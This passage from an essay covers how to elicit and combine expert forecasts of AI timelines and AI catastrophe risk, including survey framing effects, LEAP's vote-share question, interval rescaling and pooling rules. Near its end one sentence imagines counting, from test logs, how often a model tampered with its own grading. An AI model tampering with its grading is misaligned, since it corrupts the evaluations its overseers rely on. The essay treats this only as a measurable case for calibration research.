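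A person's belief about such a date is a curve that rises as the years pass. A survey can fix a year and ask how high the curve is by then, or fix a probability and ask when the curve reaches it. Both questions concern the same curve, so two large random groups should give matching answers. They did not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers:

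| Years from the survey | Group that gave a probability for each year | Group that gave a year for each probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not asked | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | not asked |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | not asked |
| 50 | not asked | 90% |

The chance reached 50% after 20 years in the group given fixed probabilities and after 40 years in the group given fixed years. Grace and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group, which gave 17 and 34 years. Fixed years had produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. The effect also appears with less ambitious milestones, such as automating the job of retail salesperson. People asked about 2043 gave a median probability of 50%, but about 85% of those asked when the probability would reach 50% named 2043 or an earlier year.

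The survey can't show why this happens, but people may take the numbers in the question as hints. Someone who must enter a year for 90% will name one, while someone who must enter a probability for a given year can express doubt with a low number. A team should use the format that its decision requires. If safeguards will take until the end of 2028 to build, the team needs the probability that a model crosses the threshold by then. It could also ask for the year at which the probability reaches 50%, and have forecasters reconcile the two answers if they conflict.

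### All tasks or all occupations

The same survey asked other researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The years in which the averaged curves reached 50% were decades apart in all three surveys:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

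This is odd because occupations consist largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues point out that the questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when four particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and then when a job they expected to be among the last would be. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates, but nobody varied these features of the questions separately.

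In a third approach, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for the question about all tasks and 93 for the question about all occupations.

These forecasts are now three years old, but the gaps between them are more useful here than the dates. No later wave of the survey seems to have been published. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon", replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The newest survey post listed on the AI Impacts blog, from October 2025, covers only methodology.

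Readers rarely see both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Adamczewski proposes merging the two sets of answers into one estimate, which reaches 50% in 2073. That would stop people from picking the date they like, but it would also hide the most useful finding, which is that replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moves the answer by 69 years. A gap that large means researchers do not have a settled view, so someone planning safeguards is better off seeing both dates.

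### Asking experts what other experts will say

LEAP recruits people whom policymakers might consult. Its first three surveys, which began in June 2025, included 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the results barely changed.

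One question in the first survey described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at most things, and it cuts years of research to months or even days. LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

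The report of 10 November 2025 presented these figures as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it will both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate's chance of winning, which may be far higher. By 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report, writing instead that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

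A little algebra shows how much a vote share leaves open. Let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it anyway if it is not. The share she expects overall is:

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

An answer of 23% fixes *s* but leaves three unknowns, so very different beliefs can lie behind it:

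| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not (*b*) | Her probability of rapid progress (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 40% | 5% | 51% |

Reporting the expected share is the best strategy if answers are scored by squared error. LEAP used this score, according to titotal, a pseudonymous writer who published a detailed analysis of the mistake. Under squared error, someone who gives the event a 23% chance, and expects a share of 90% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 36%. If the penalty were the absolute distance from the true share, she should answer 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

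Probably few panelists worked through any of this. As titotal points out, the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what LEAP was asking. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The corrected sentence matches the question, but some panelists probably meant their answers as probabilities, and rewording the sentence can't separate those answers from the rest.

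LEAP asked the question indirectly because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a settled answer it could not reward accuracy or compare forecasters. A vote of the panel provides that answer. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that an expert who would stubbornly call progress rapid whatever happens may still be able to predict what other experts will say. He also argued that the error changes little because each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the other results stand, but considers this a key question because so few of the other questions were about AI progress as a whole.

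The indirect method works when everyone will agree on the outcome. Bouchard imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Under squared error, someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51%, as in the first row of the table, because the experts will all say yes or all say no. Bouchard thought that person would have to answer 100%. AI progress is different because experts don't agree even about the present. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option and worried that it would anchor people's answers. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

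titotal's proposed replacement is to ask separately for the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose it if progress really were rapid. LEAP could score the last two against the 2030 vote, and the first is what most readers want to know. The extra questions take time, but a panel that already reads three pages of scenarios can probably spare it.

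LEAP's spring 2026 survey used a better form for its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle this, although the result is still a matter of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post defines AGI by "top human performance", a higher bar, so readers should check the question's wording before quoting the answer.

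### Conditional questions

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, conditional on that, a median arrival date of 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and would not reach 50% until some years later. A headline that gave 2050 as the expected date would leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

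Forecasters can also use conditional questions to estimate what a test result would mean before anyone has it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, given various hypothetical findings. An evaluation team could do the same with its own thresholds, since it is easier to agree on what a score of 80% implies while nobody has a financial stake in the score.

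For a distant outcome, such as a catastrophe by 2100, the difficulty is choosing early questions that bear on it. Let *u* be a forecaster's current probability of the outcome and *c* the probability of an early event. Let *u*₁ be the probability she would give the outcome if the early event happened, and *u*₀ the probability if it did not. The answers must satisfy *u* = *cu*₁ + (1 − *c*)*u*₀, which is a useful check, since people who estimate the four numbers separately often break this rule. One simple measure of an early question's value is the share of her uncertainty that the answer should remove:

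[*c*(*u*₁ − *u*)² + (1 − *c*)(*u*₀ − *u*)²] / [*u*(1 − *u*)]

The top line has the same form as discrimination in the Brier score, and the bottom line is the base uncertainty. With *u* at 10%, three early questions might compare like this:

| Early event | Its chance (*c*) | Outcome if it happens (*u*₁) | Outcome if not (*u*₀) | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly likely warning sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
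| A near-certain sign that hardly ever occurs | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| A popular topic with little bearing on the outcome | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.1% |

The most dramatic event is not the most useful one to ask about, because it will almost certainly not happen and we would learn almost nothing from its absence. An earlier event can be an informative warning sign even if it does not cause the catastrophe and preventing it would do nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

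McCaslin and colleagues developed forecasting questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interview started from the person's probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then named intermediate events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers call the linked events a conditional tree. They turned the events into 75 questions that could be resolved. For example, they replaced a vague worry that AI systems might take control of people's lives through administration with a list of measurable events that could happen by 2030, such as AI systems keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

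Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The best new question removed only about 6% of the uncertainty, while the best popular one removed 0.3%.

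The ratio of nine slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the forecasting sites weren't trying to find questions that bear on extinction. People also made each estimate in a minute or less, and the estimates record how they expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they will. A more practical problem is that the top question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would fail. Forecasters would learn a lot from the answer, but too late for it to be much use as a warning. A team that wants time to act should choose a question that resolves earlier, even if it is less informative.

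Which questions are informative also depends on who is forecasting. The superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical about extinction, learned most from questions about concrete harms. The experts, who were mostly worried, put more weight on capabilities and on whether developers had managed to align their systems, meaning make them pursue the goals people intend. A team with both kinds of forecaster should therefore include questions that would change each group's estimates. The full procedure takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A small team could start by having each member name one event in the coming year that would change their estimate, then turning each event into a question with a date and a judge.

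## Asking one expert for a probability or a range

Even when a question is precise, such as whether a model will cross a given threshold by 2028, an expert may not have a probability ready. Most people work one out when asked, and the way the interviewer asks can change the result.

### Quantiles, bins and the four-step interval

Suppose a developer asks an expert how many years will pass before some AI model crosses a capability threshold. A best guess alone is of limited use if the developer needs to know how early this could happen. The developer needs the expert's distribution, meaning her probabilities for all the possible answers. There are three common ways to elicit it.

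In the quantile method, the interviewer fixes the probabilities and the expert gives the values. If she sees a 10% chance that a model will cross the threshold within one year, then one year is her 10% quantile. Interviewers often ask for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and the outer two form an 80% credible interval. Having to name an early date and a late one helps keep her from considering only the most likely case.

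In the bin method, the interviewer instead fixes the values, for example less than one year, one to two, two to five, five to ten, and more than ten years or never, and the expert divides 100% among them. She has to consider every part of the scale, even parts she would otherwise have ignored, and the bins can include "never", which a question about dates leaves out. But the choice of bins can influence her answer. An expert with no firm view may spread her probability fairly evenly over whatever bins she sees, so splitting the last one in two could raise the probability she gives to late dates. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a similar problem with medical experts who marked probabilities about oesophageal cancer on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The line gave them very little guidance, and when they had to put several marks on it, they seemed to space them to look good.

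Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published the third method, the four-step interval, in 2010, and some cyber risk models now use it. The expert gives the lowest value she finds realistic, then the highest, then her best guess, and finally her confidence that the truth lies between the first two. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen or given. Because she states her confidence last, she can choose a range that makes sense to her instead of having to find one that matches a preset 90%. However, two experts' ranges cannot be compared until someone converts them to the same confidence level.

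### How often the ranges miss

The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports three online experiments in which Canadians and Americans used a version of the four-step method on 18 questions each, such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. The researchers rescaled everyone's ranges to 80% confidence and counted the hits:

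| Experiment | People in the analysis | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 80% | 65% |
| 1b | 217 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 154 | 80% | 62% |

Ranges that should have missed the true value one time in five missed it about one time in three. They came from members of the public answering general questions, so we can't use these figures to decide how far to widen an AI expert's range. The rescaling may also have slightly raised or lowered the hit rates, for reasons shown in the worked example below. Still, decades of earlier work also found overconfidence, including in the Canadian analysts' 90% ranges.

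The problem seems to be worst at high levels of confidence. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. This makes safety planning harder, because it depends on the early end of a wide range. An interviewer can ask for a 70% range, which the expert can probably judge better, but then has to guess the shape of the expert's distribution outside that range.

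The same three experiments tested whether the order of the steps matters. Half the participants gave their best guess first, and the other half gave it last, after building a range and stating their confidence. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or the hit rate. If anchoring were a serious problem, the group that guessed first should have given narrower ranges and missed more often. Eight of nine tests also found that order had no significant effect on the accuracy of the best guess, though pooling the experiments showed a small advantage (0.285 standard deviations) for building the range first.

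The effect may be small partly because people who gave their best guess first knew the questions about a range were coming, and may have thought about the extremes anyway. A team that needs a range should probably keep the usual order, since it takes no extra work. If the team needs only a best guess, the gain is too small to justify three extra questions.

In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of four answers were also incomplete or inconsistent, for instance because the best guess lay outside the range. The share fell to 11% in the third experiment, which added reminders and a stricter attention check. Any online form for experts should reject a best guess outside the stated range, which is easier than correcting the mistake later.

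### Other ways to get a wider range or a better guess

Some changes have helped more than reordering the steps. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a single 80% range and others for its two ends separately, each with 90% confidence that the truth lay on the inner side. The two requests are equivalent, but the people who gave a single range were more overconfident. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) took the low end from one group and the high end from another, which gave wider ranges than when the same people supplied both. This is probably because someone who has to defend a low figure looks for evidence that supports it, and then has to look again for the high one. An expert who is asked how a model might cross the threshold within a year may think of a sudden improvement in training methods. If she is also asked why it might take ten years, she may think of a shortage of chips, which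 would not have occurred to her when she was thinking about early dates.

Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people were less overconfident when they chose a range and then stated their confidence in it than when they had to produce a range for a preset confidence level. This supports the last step of the four-step method, though the evidence for the order of the other steps is weak. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that two other methods show promise. In one, people give probabilities for bins that cover the whole scale. In the other, the interviewer proposes a range, asks how likely it is to contain the truth, and adjusts it until the answer reaches the target. For the threshold question, the interviewer might start with two to six years. If the expert says 45%, the interviewer could try one to ten years next, and keep adjusting the range until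 she says 80%.

Experts can also improve a best guess by arguing against it. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people make an estimate, assume it was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second one. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the average from people who had simply answered twice. The instruction resembles the premortem from calibration courses, but here the expert keeps her first answer and averages it with the second. If she first says four years and then says seven, her estimate becomes five and a half.

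For yes-or-no questions, Williams and Mandel (2007) found that people judged more accurately when the question mentioned both possibilities, as in "How likely is it that a model will cross the threshold by 2028, rather than not cross it?" An interviewer can also ask for several probabilities that have to fit together. Suppose an expert gives 40% to a crossing by the end of 2028 and, some questions later, 70% to no crossing by then. The two should add up to 100% but total 110%, and the smallest adjustment takes five points from each, giving 35% and 65%. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) made this kind of correction to sets of four related judgments and improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations, over three times the gain from putting the range first. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a team that has time for four questions may well do better to ask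 for four related probabilities than for a range. With a live expert, it is better to point out the conflict and let her resolve it, since she may have misread a question.

### Turning a 60% range into a 90% range

Suppose the expert has now gone through the four steps. She expects a model to cross the threshold in 4 years, with a range of 1.5 to 10 years that she holds at 60% confidence. The developer wants a 90% range. The usual formulas, which the 2020 experiments also used, stretch each side of the range in proportion to the confidence:

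- new low end = best guess − (best guess − low end) × target ÷ stated confidence
- new high end = best guess + (high end − best guess) × target ÷ stated confidence

The target divided by the stated confidence is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so the low end becomes 4 − 2.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 years and the high end becomes 4 + 6 × 1.5 = 13 years. That range looks reasonable, though the low end is rather early. But if the expert had given a low end of 1 year, the formula would give 4 − 3 × 1.5 = −0.5, and the 90% range would start six months in the past even though the event hasn't happened yet.

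Cutting the range off at zero would remove the negative values but leave the formulas uncorrected, and they also distort the high end. At 100% confidence, they put it at 4 + 6 × 100 ÷ 60 = 14 years. An expert who left a 40% chance outside her range would then appear certain that a model will cross the threshold within 14 years, which she never said. Linear rescaling assumes that probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess and then stops abruptly, whereas people's beliefs about technology usually tail off slowly, especially towards late dates.

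A logarithmic scale solves the first problem because it multiplies the best guess by positive ratios, so the number of years stays positive. Her low end is 0.375 times her best guess and her high end is 2.5 times it. Raising these ratios to the power of 1.5, instead of multiplying the distances by 1.5, gives a low end of 4 × 0.375^1.5 ≈ 0.9 years and a high end of 4 × 2.5^1.5 ≈ 16 years.

Fitting a distribution also solves the second problem. The lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, is a common choice for waiting times. If the 40% outside her range is split equally, she sees a 20% chance of a crossing before 1.5 years and a 20% chance of one after 10 years. The middle of the curve is the square root of 1.5 × 10, or 3.9 years, very close to her best guess. The upper end of her range is 2.58 times that. On the logarithmic scale, the ends of a 90% range lie 1.95 times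 as far from the middle as the ends of a 60% range, so the upper end of her 90% range is 2.58^1.95, or about 6.4, times the middle. Dividing and multiplying 3.9 by 6.4 gives a 90% range of 0.6 to 25 years.

| Method | 90% range if her low end is 1.5 years | 90% range if her low end is 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rescaling | 0.25 to 13 years | −0.5 to 13 years |
| Rescaling on a logarithmic scale | 0.9 to 16 years | 0.5 to 16 years |
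| Lognormal distribution | 0.6 to 25 years | 0.3 to 30 years |

All three methods start from the same answers, so the difference between 13 and 25 years comes entirely from assumptions about the shape of her distribution. Anyone who publishes only the 90% range should say which method produced it. The expert should also see what the fitted curve implies. In the first case, it gives an 11% chance of a crossing within one year and a 5% chance that the wait will exceed 25 years. If she thinks the chance of a crossing within one year is only 3%, the curve is wrong about the period that matters most to the developer, and she should say so before anyone uses it for planning.

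The calculation also assumes that her 60% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. Suppose past questions show that they do so only 45% of the time. If we treat her range as a 45% range, the same lognormal method gives a 90% range of 0.3 to 53 years. This range is wide, but it fairly reflects what someone with that record knows about dates.

A lognormal distribution also assumes that a model will eventually cross the threshold. If the expert doubts this, the interviewer can ask separately whether a model will ever cross it and, if so, when, as LEAP did for AGI. If the expert gives a 10% chance that no model ever will, the 11% chance of a crossing within a year becomes 0.9 × 11%, or about 10%.

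### Very small probabilities

Experts find it even harder to judge probabilities far below 1%, and the right probabilities for some AI catastrophes may be that low. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes asking doctors to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics and say how many would have some feature of the disease. Oesophageal cancer is so rare in the Netherlands that the doctors found this nearly impossible. They also had trouble with questions about lotteries, which work much like the equivalent-bet test, because they often could not imagine the rare or unethical situations involved. The lottery method was also far too slow for a project that needed several thousand probabilities.

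A survey about human extinction failed much more badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The organisers also surveyed 912 US college graduates, whose median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

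They then gave the same people a different form, which first showed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million. If a developer's limit were 1 in 10,000, the 5% estimate for extinction would be 500 times too high, while the 1-in-15-million estimate would be 1,500 times lower than the limit.

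Because the second form changed two things at once, these results don't show whether the odds or the examples made the difference:

| | Percentages | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | not asked |
| Examples, some of them very rare | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The examples certainly had some effect. Ezra Karger, who led the research, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples. Several people picked the lowest number on the list, whatever it was, so their answers depended on where the list stopped. Karger isn't sure whether they had no idea how small that number was or meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of.

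The odds format may have an effect of its own. In the discussion below the Institute's announcement, one reader argued that people mostly see percentages used for elections and other events with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and odds used for lotteries. Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might then write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other, and mean the same thing. Another reader suspected that the examples caused most of the difference, and proposed showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with only common examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). That experiment would fill, or nearly fill, the empty cells of the table. Until someone runs it, the survey is good evidence that the format and examples together affect people's answers, but not that odds are better than percentages.

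Neither answer is obviously closer to what people believe. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at around 15%. Many people seem to use a low percentage to express a mood more than an estimate. But an answer of 1 in 15 million is not a considered judgment either if they reached it by picking a point near the bottom of a list.

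### Whether experts have the same problem

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both points are plausible, but the reader who had raised the issue answered that nobody had measured the size of the difference. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would be far less affected than the public. Yet the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, which would nearly eliminate the disagreement between the two groups.

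Experts may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' first median answer was 6%. They may instead have agreed with the list for good reasons, or have come from the same circles as the people who made those estimates. Superforecasters disagreed widely despite their skill with probabilities. Their highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one, a difference that is invisible on an ordinary percentage scale because most of the answers are near 0%.

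When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger in 2024, his team had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* had listed better methods for low probabilities as one of five research topics for the Institute, and Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not say which and warned that the finding might not hold up.

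Such experiments are possible because many rare events have known frequencies. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. This is only one case, and extinction has no comparable death statistics, so a format that works for stings might not work for extinction. Karger suggests moving toward such questions in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill someone 50 years from now, where past data are relevant but not decisive.

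AI evaluators could run a similar test on their own records. A team with logs of 100,000 test runs could ask its members how often a model tampered with its own grading, vary the format of the question, and compare the answers with a count from the logs.

### A procedure for rare events

Until there is better evidence, a logarithmic scale is a sensible default, because it puts 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 at clearly different positions. *The Improbability Scale* proposes using minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability, so each extra point means an event is ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The public's two median answers on extinction score 1.3 and 7.2. However, a scale from 0 to 10 could create its own anchor, because an unsure person may choose the middle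 score of 5, which means 1 in 100,000.

An interviewer could therefore begin with the order of magnitude, asking whether the event is more or less likely than 1 in 100, then 1 in 1,000, and so on. The expert can then narrow the range and compare her answer with known events that are more likely and less likely. These examples should cover the whole scale evenly, including common events, so that the list doesn't suggest an answer. Then the interviewer can check the number against the expert's other estimates. If she gives 1% to an AI catastrophe of any kind and 0.8% to one that starts with a cyberattack, she is implying that four out of five such catastrophes would start that way, which she may not believe.

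Finally, the interviewer should ask again in the other format, preferably on another day. An expert who says 0.1% one week and "1 in 1,200" the next has a fairly stable view. If the second answer is 1 in 5 million, the developer should treat her view as unsettled and record both numbers, along with the examples she saw. Averaging would not help much, because the arithmetic mean is about 0.05%, half the higher answer, and would barely change if the lower answer were even smaller.

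## Combining the estimates of several experts and AI models

Suppose a developer asks three experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and they answer 0.1%, 5% and 25%. The developer may need a single figure to compare with a limit in its safety policy. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling, and the result depends heavily on the rule used to combine them.

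### Four pooling rules

Let *p*₁ to *pₙ* be the estimates of *n* experts. The common rules are:

- Mean: (*p*₁ + … + *pₙ*)/*n*.
- Median: the middle estimate, or the mean of the middle two if *n* is even.
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each estimate into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root. If the result is *o*, the pooled probability is *o*/(1 + *o*).
- Weighted mean: *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *wₙpₙ*, where the weights add up to 1 and reflect how well each expert did on test questions.

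The three experts' odds are 0.001, 0.053 and 0.333. The cube root of their product is 0.026, which is a probability of 2.5%. The table compares this with the mean and the median, and shows what happens when one expert changes their answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 25% | 10.0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 25% | 10.0% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |

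The mean mostly follows the highest estimate. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so a tenfold cut in the lowest estimate halves it, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero however high the other estimates are. Neither change affects the median. That protects it from typing errors and from people who exaggerate to move the result, but it also limits the influence of an outlier who knows something the others don't.

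The mean suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks all three are making noisy estimates of the same odds. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether you update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a test result triples everyone's odds, it triples the pooled odds too. With the mean, tripling the odds before pooling gives 21%, and tripling them afterward gives 25%. But if the experts give separate estimates for catastrophes that start with a cyberattack and for all others, the means of the two sets add up to the mean for any catastrophe. The other two rules don't guarantee this.

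The mean is probably the safest default for comparison with a risk limit, because a competent expert's estimate of 25% should worry a developer even if two colleagues disagree. The median is easier to explain as a summary of a large panel's views. The developer should choose a rule before seeing the answers, because a developer that can choose between 10%, 5% and 2.5% afterwards can usually get the result it wanted.

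Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known way to earn weights. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows and the expert does not. For a calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low quantile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the high quantile, and 5% above that. Let *N* be the number of questions, *t* the expected share in each of these four regions and *s* the share that actually fell there. The organiser calculates:

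*D* = 2*N* × the sum over regions of *s* ln(*s*/*t*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Each expert's weight is this score times a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts below a cutoff get no weight.

The calibration score falls steeply as misses increase. With 20 seed questions, an expert's 90% ranges should miss two true values. If they miss four, with the misses split evenly above and below the ranges and the hits split evenly above and below the medians, *D* is 1.8 and the score is 0.62. If they miss eight, split the same way, *D* is 12.4 and the score is 0.006. The expert who misses eight would get about a hundredth of the weight of the one who misses four if their ranges were equally wide.

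If the experts in our example had earned weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, in order from the least to the most worried, the weighted mean would be 4.6%. With the weights reversed, it would be 14.5%. Weighting does not always matter this much. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reanalysed a study in which ice-sheet specialists forecast sea-level rise. The published median based on Cooke's weights was close to the equally weighted median. For AI, seed questions could come from unpublished evaluation results. The answers would show which experts understand current models, but those experts may not be the most accurate about a catastrophe in 2050.

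### Pushing the result toward 0 or 1

All these rules keep the pooled estimate between the lowest and highest individual estimates, which can be too cautious. Suppose three forecasters start from 50% and each learns one fact that justifies 70%. Every rule would then give a pooled estimate of 70%. But if the facts are independent, someone who knew all three would multiply the even starting odds by 7/3 three times and reach 93%.

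Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. Here *a* = 3 turns 70% into 93%. If all three forecasters had read the same news article, 70% would already be right and extremizing would make the pooled forecast overconfident. Extremizing therefore helps most when people have separate information and have not yet talked, and it is risky after they have shared everything in a discussion. With enough resolved questions, an analyst can estimate *a* in the same way as the *α* in the calibration formula for novices judging cell images. An estimate below 1 means that the pooled probability should move closer to 50%.

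Extremizing needs more care with rare events because the usual formula pushes estimates away from 50%. Suppose the base rate is 1% and three experts have each found independent evidence that raises it to 5%. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 5.2 three times and reach 59%. Extremizing the pooled 5% with *a* = 3 gives 0.015%, which is below the base rate. Extremizing the change from the base rate would fix this, but experts don't agree on a base rate for AI catastrophe, and there are no resolved catastrophes from which to estimate *a*, so a developer should not extremize their pooled forecast.

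### What a single figure hides

A pooled 5% could come from three experts who all said 5%, or from three who said 0.1%, 5% and 25%. In the second case, more research might change a developer's plans, because at least one expert must be badly wrong.

Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published a pooled figure of 9.7% for one AI risk together with the six estimates behind it (10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%). The pooled figure matches the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean would have been 17% and the median 13%. The forecasters' comments are even more useful, because they show that some of the disagreement is about when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive, and that some of the individual figures are very unsettled. One forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrives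 and 20% if it doesn't, which gives 40% overall. Another wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

When experts give ranges for a quantity, total uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their best guesses

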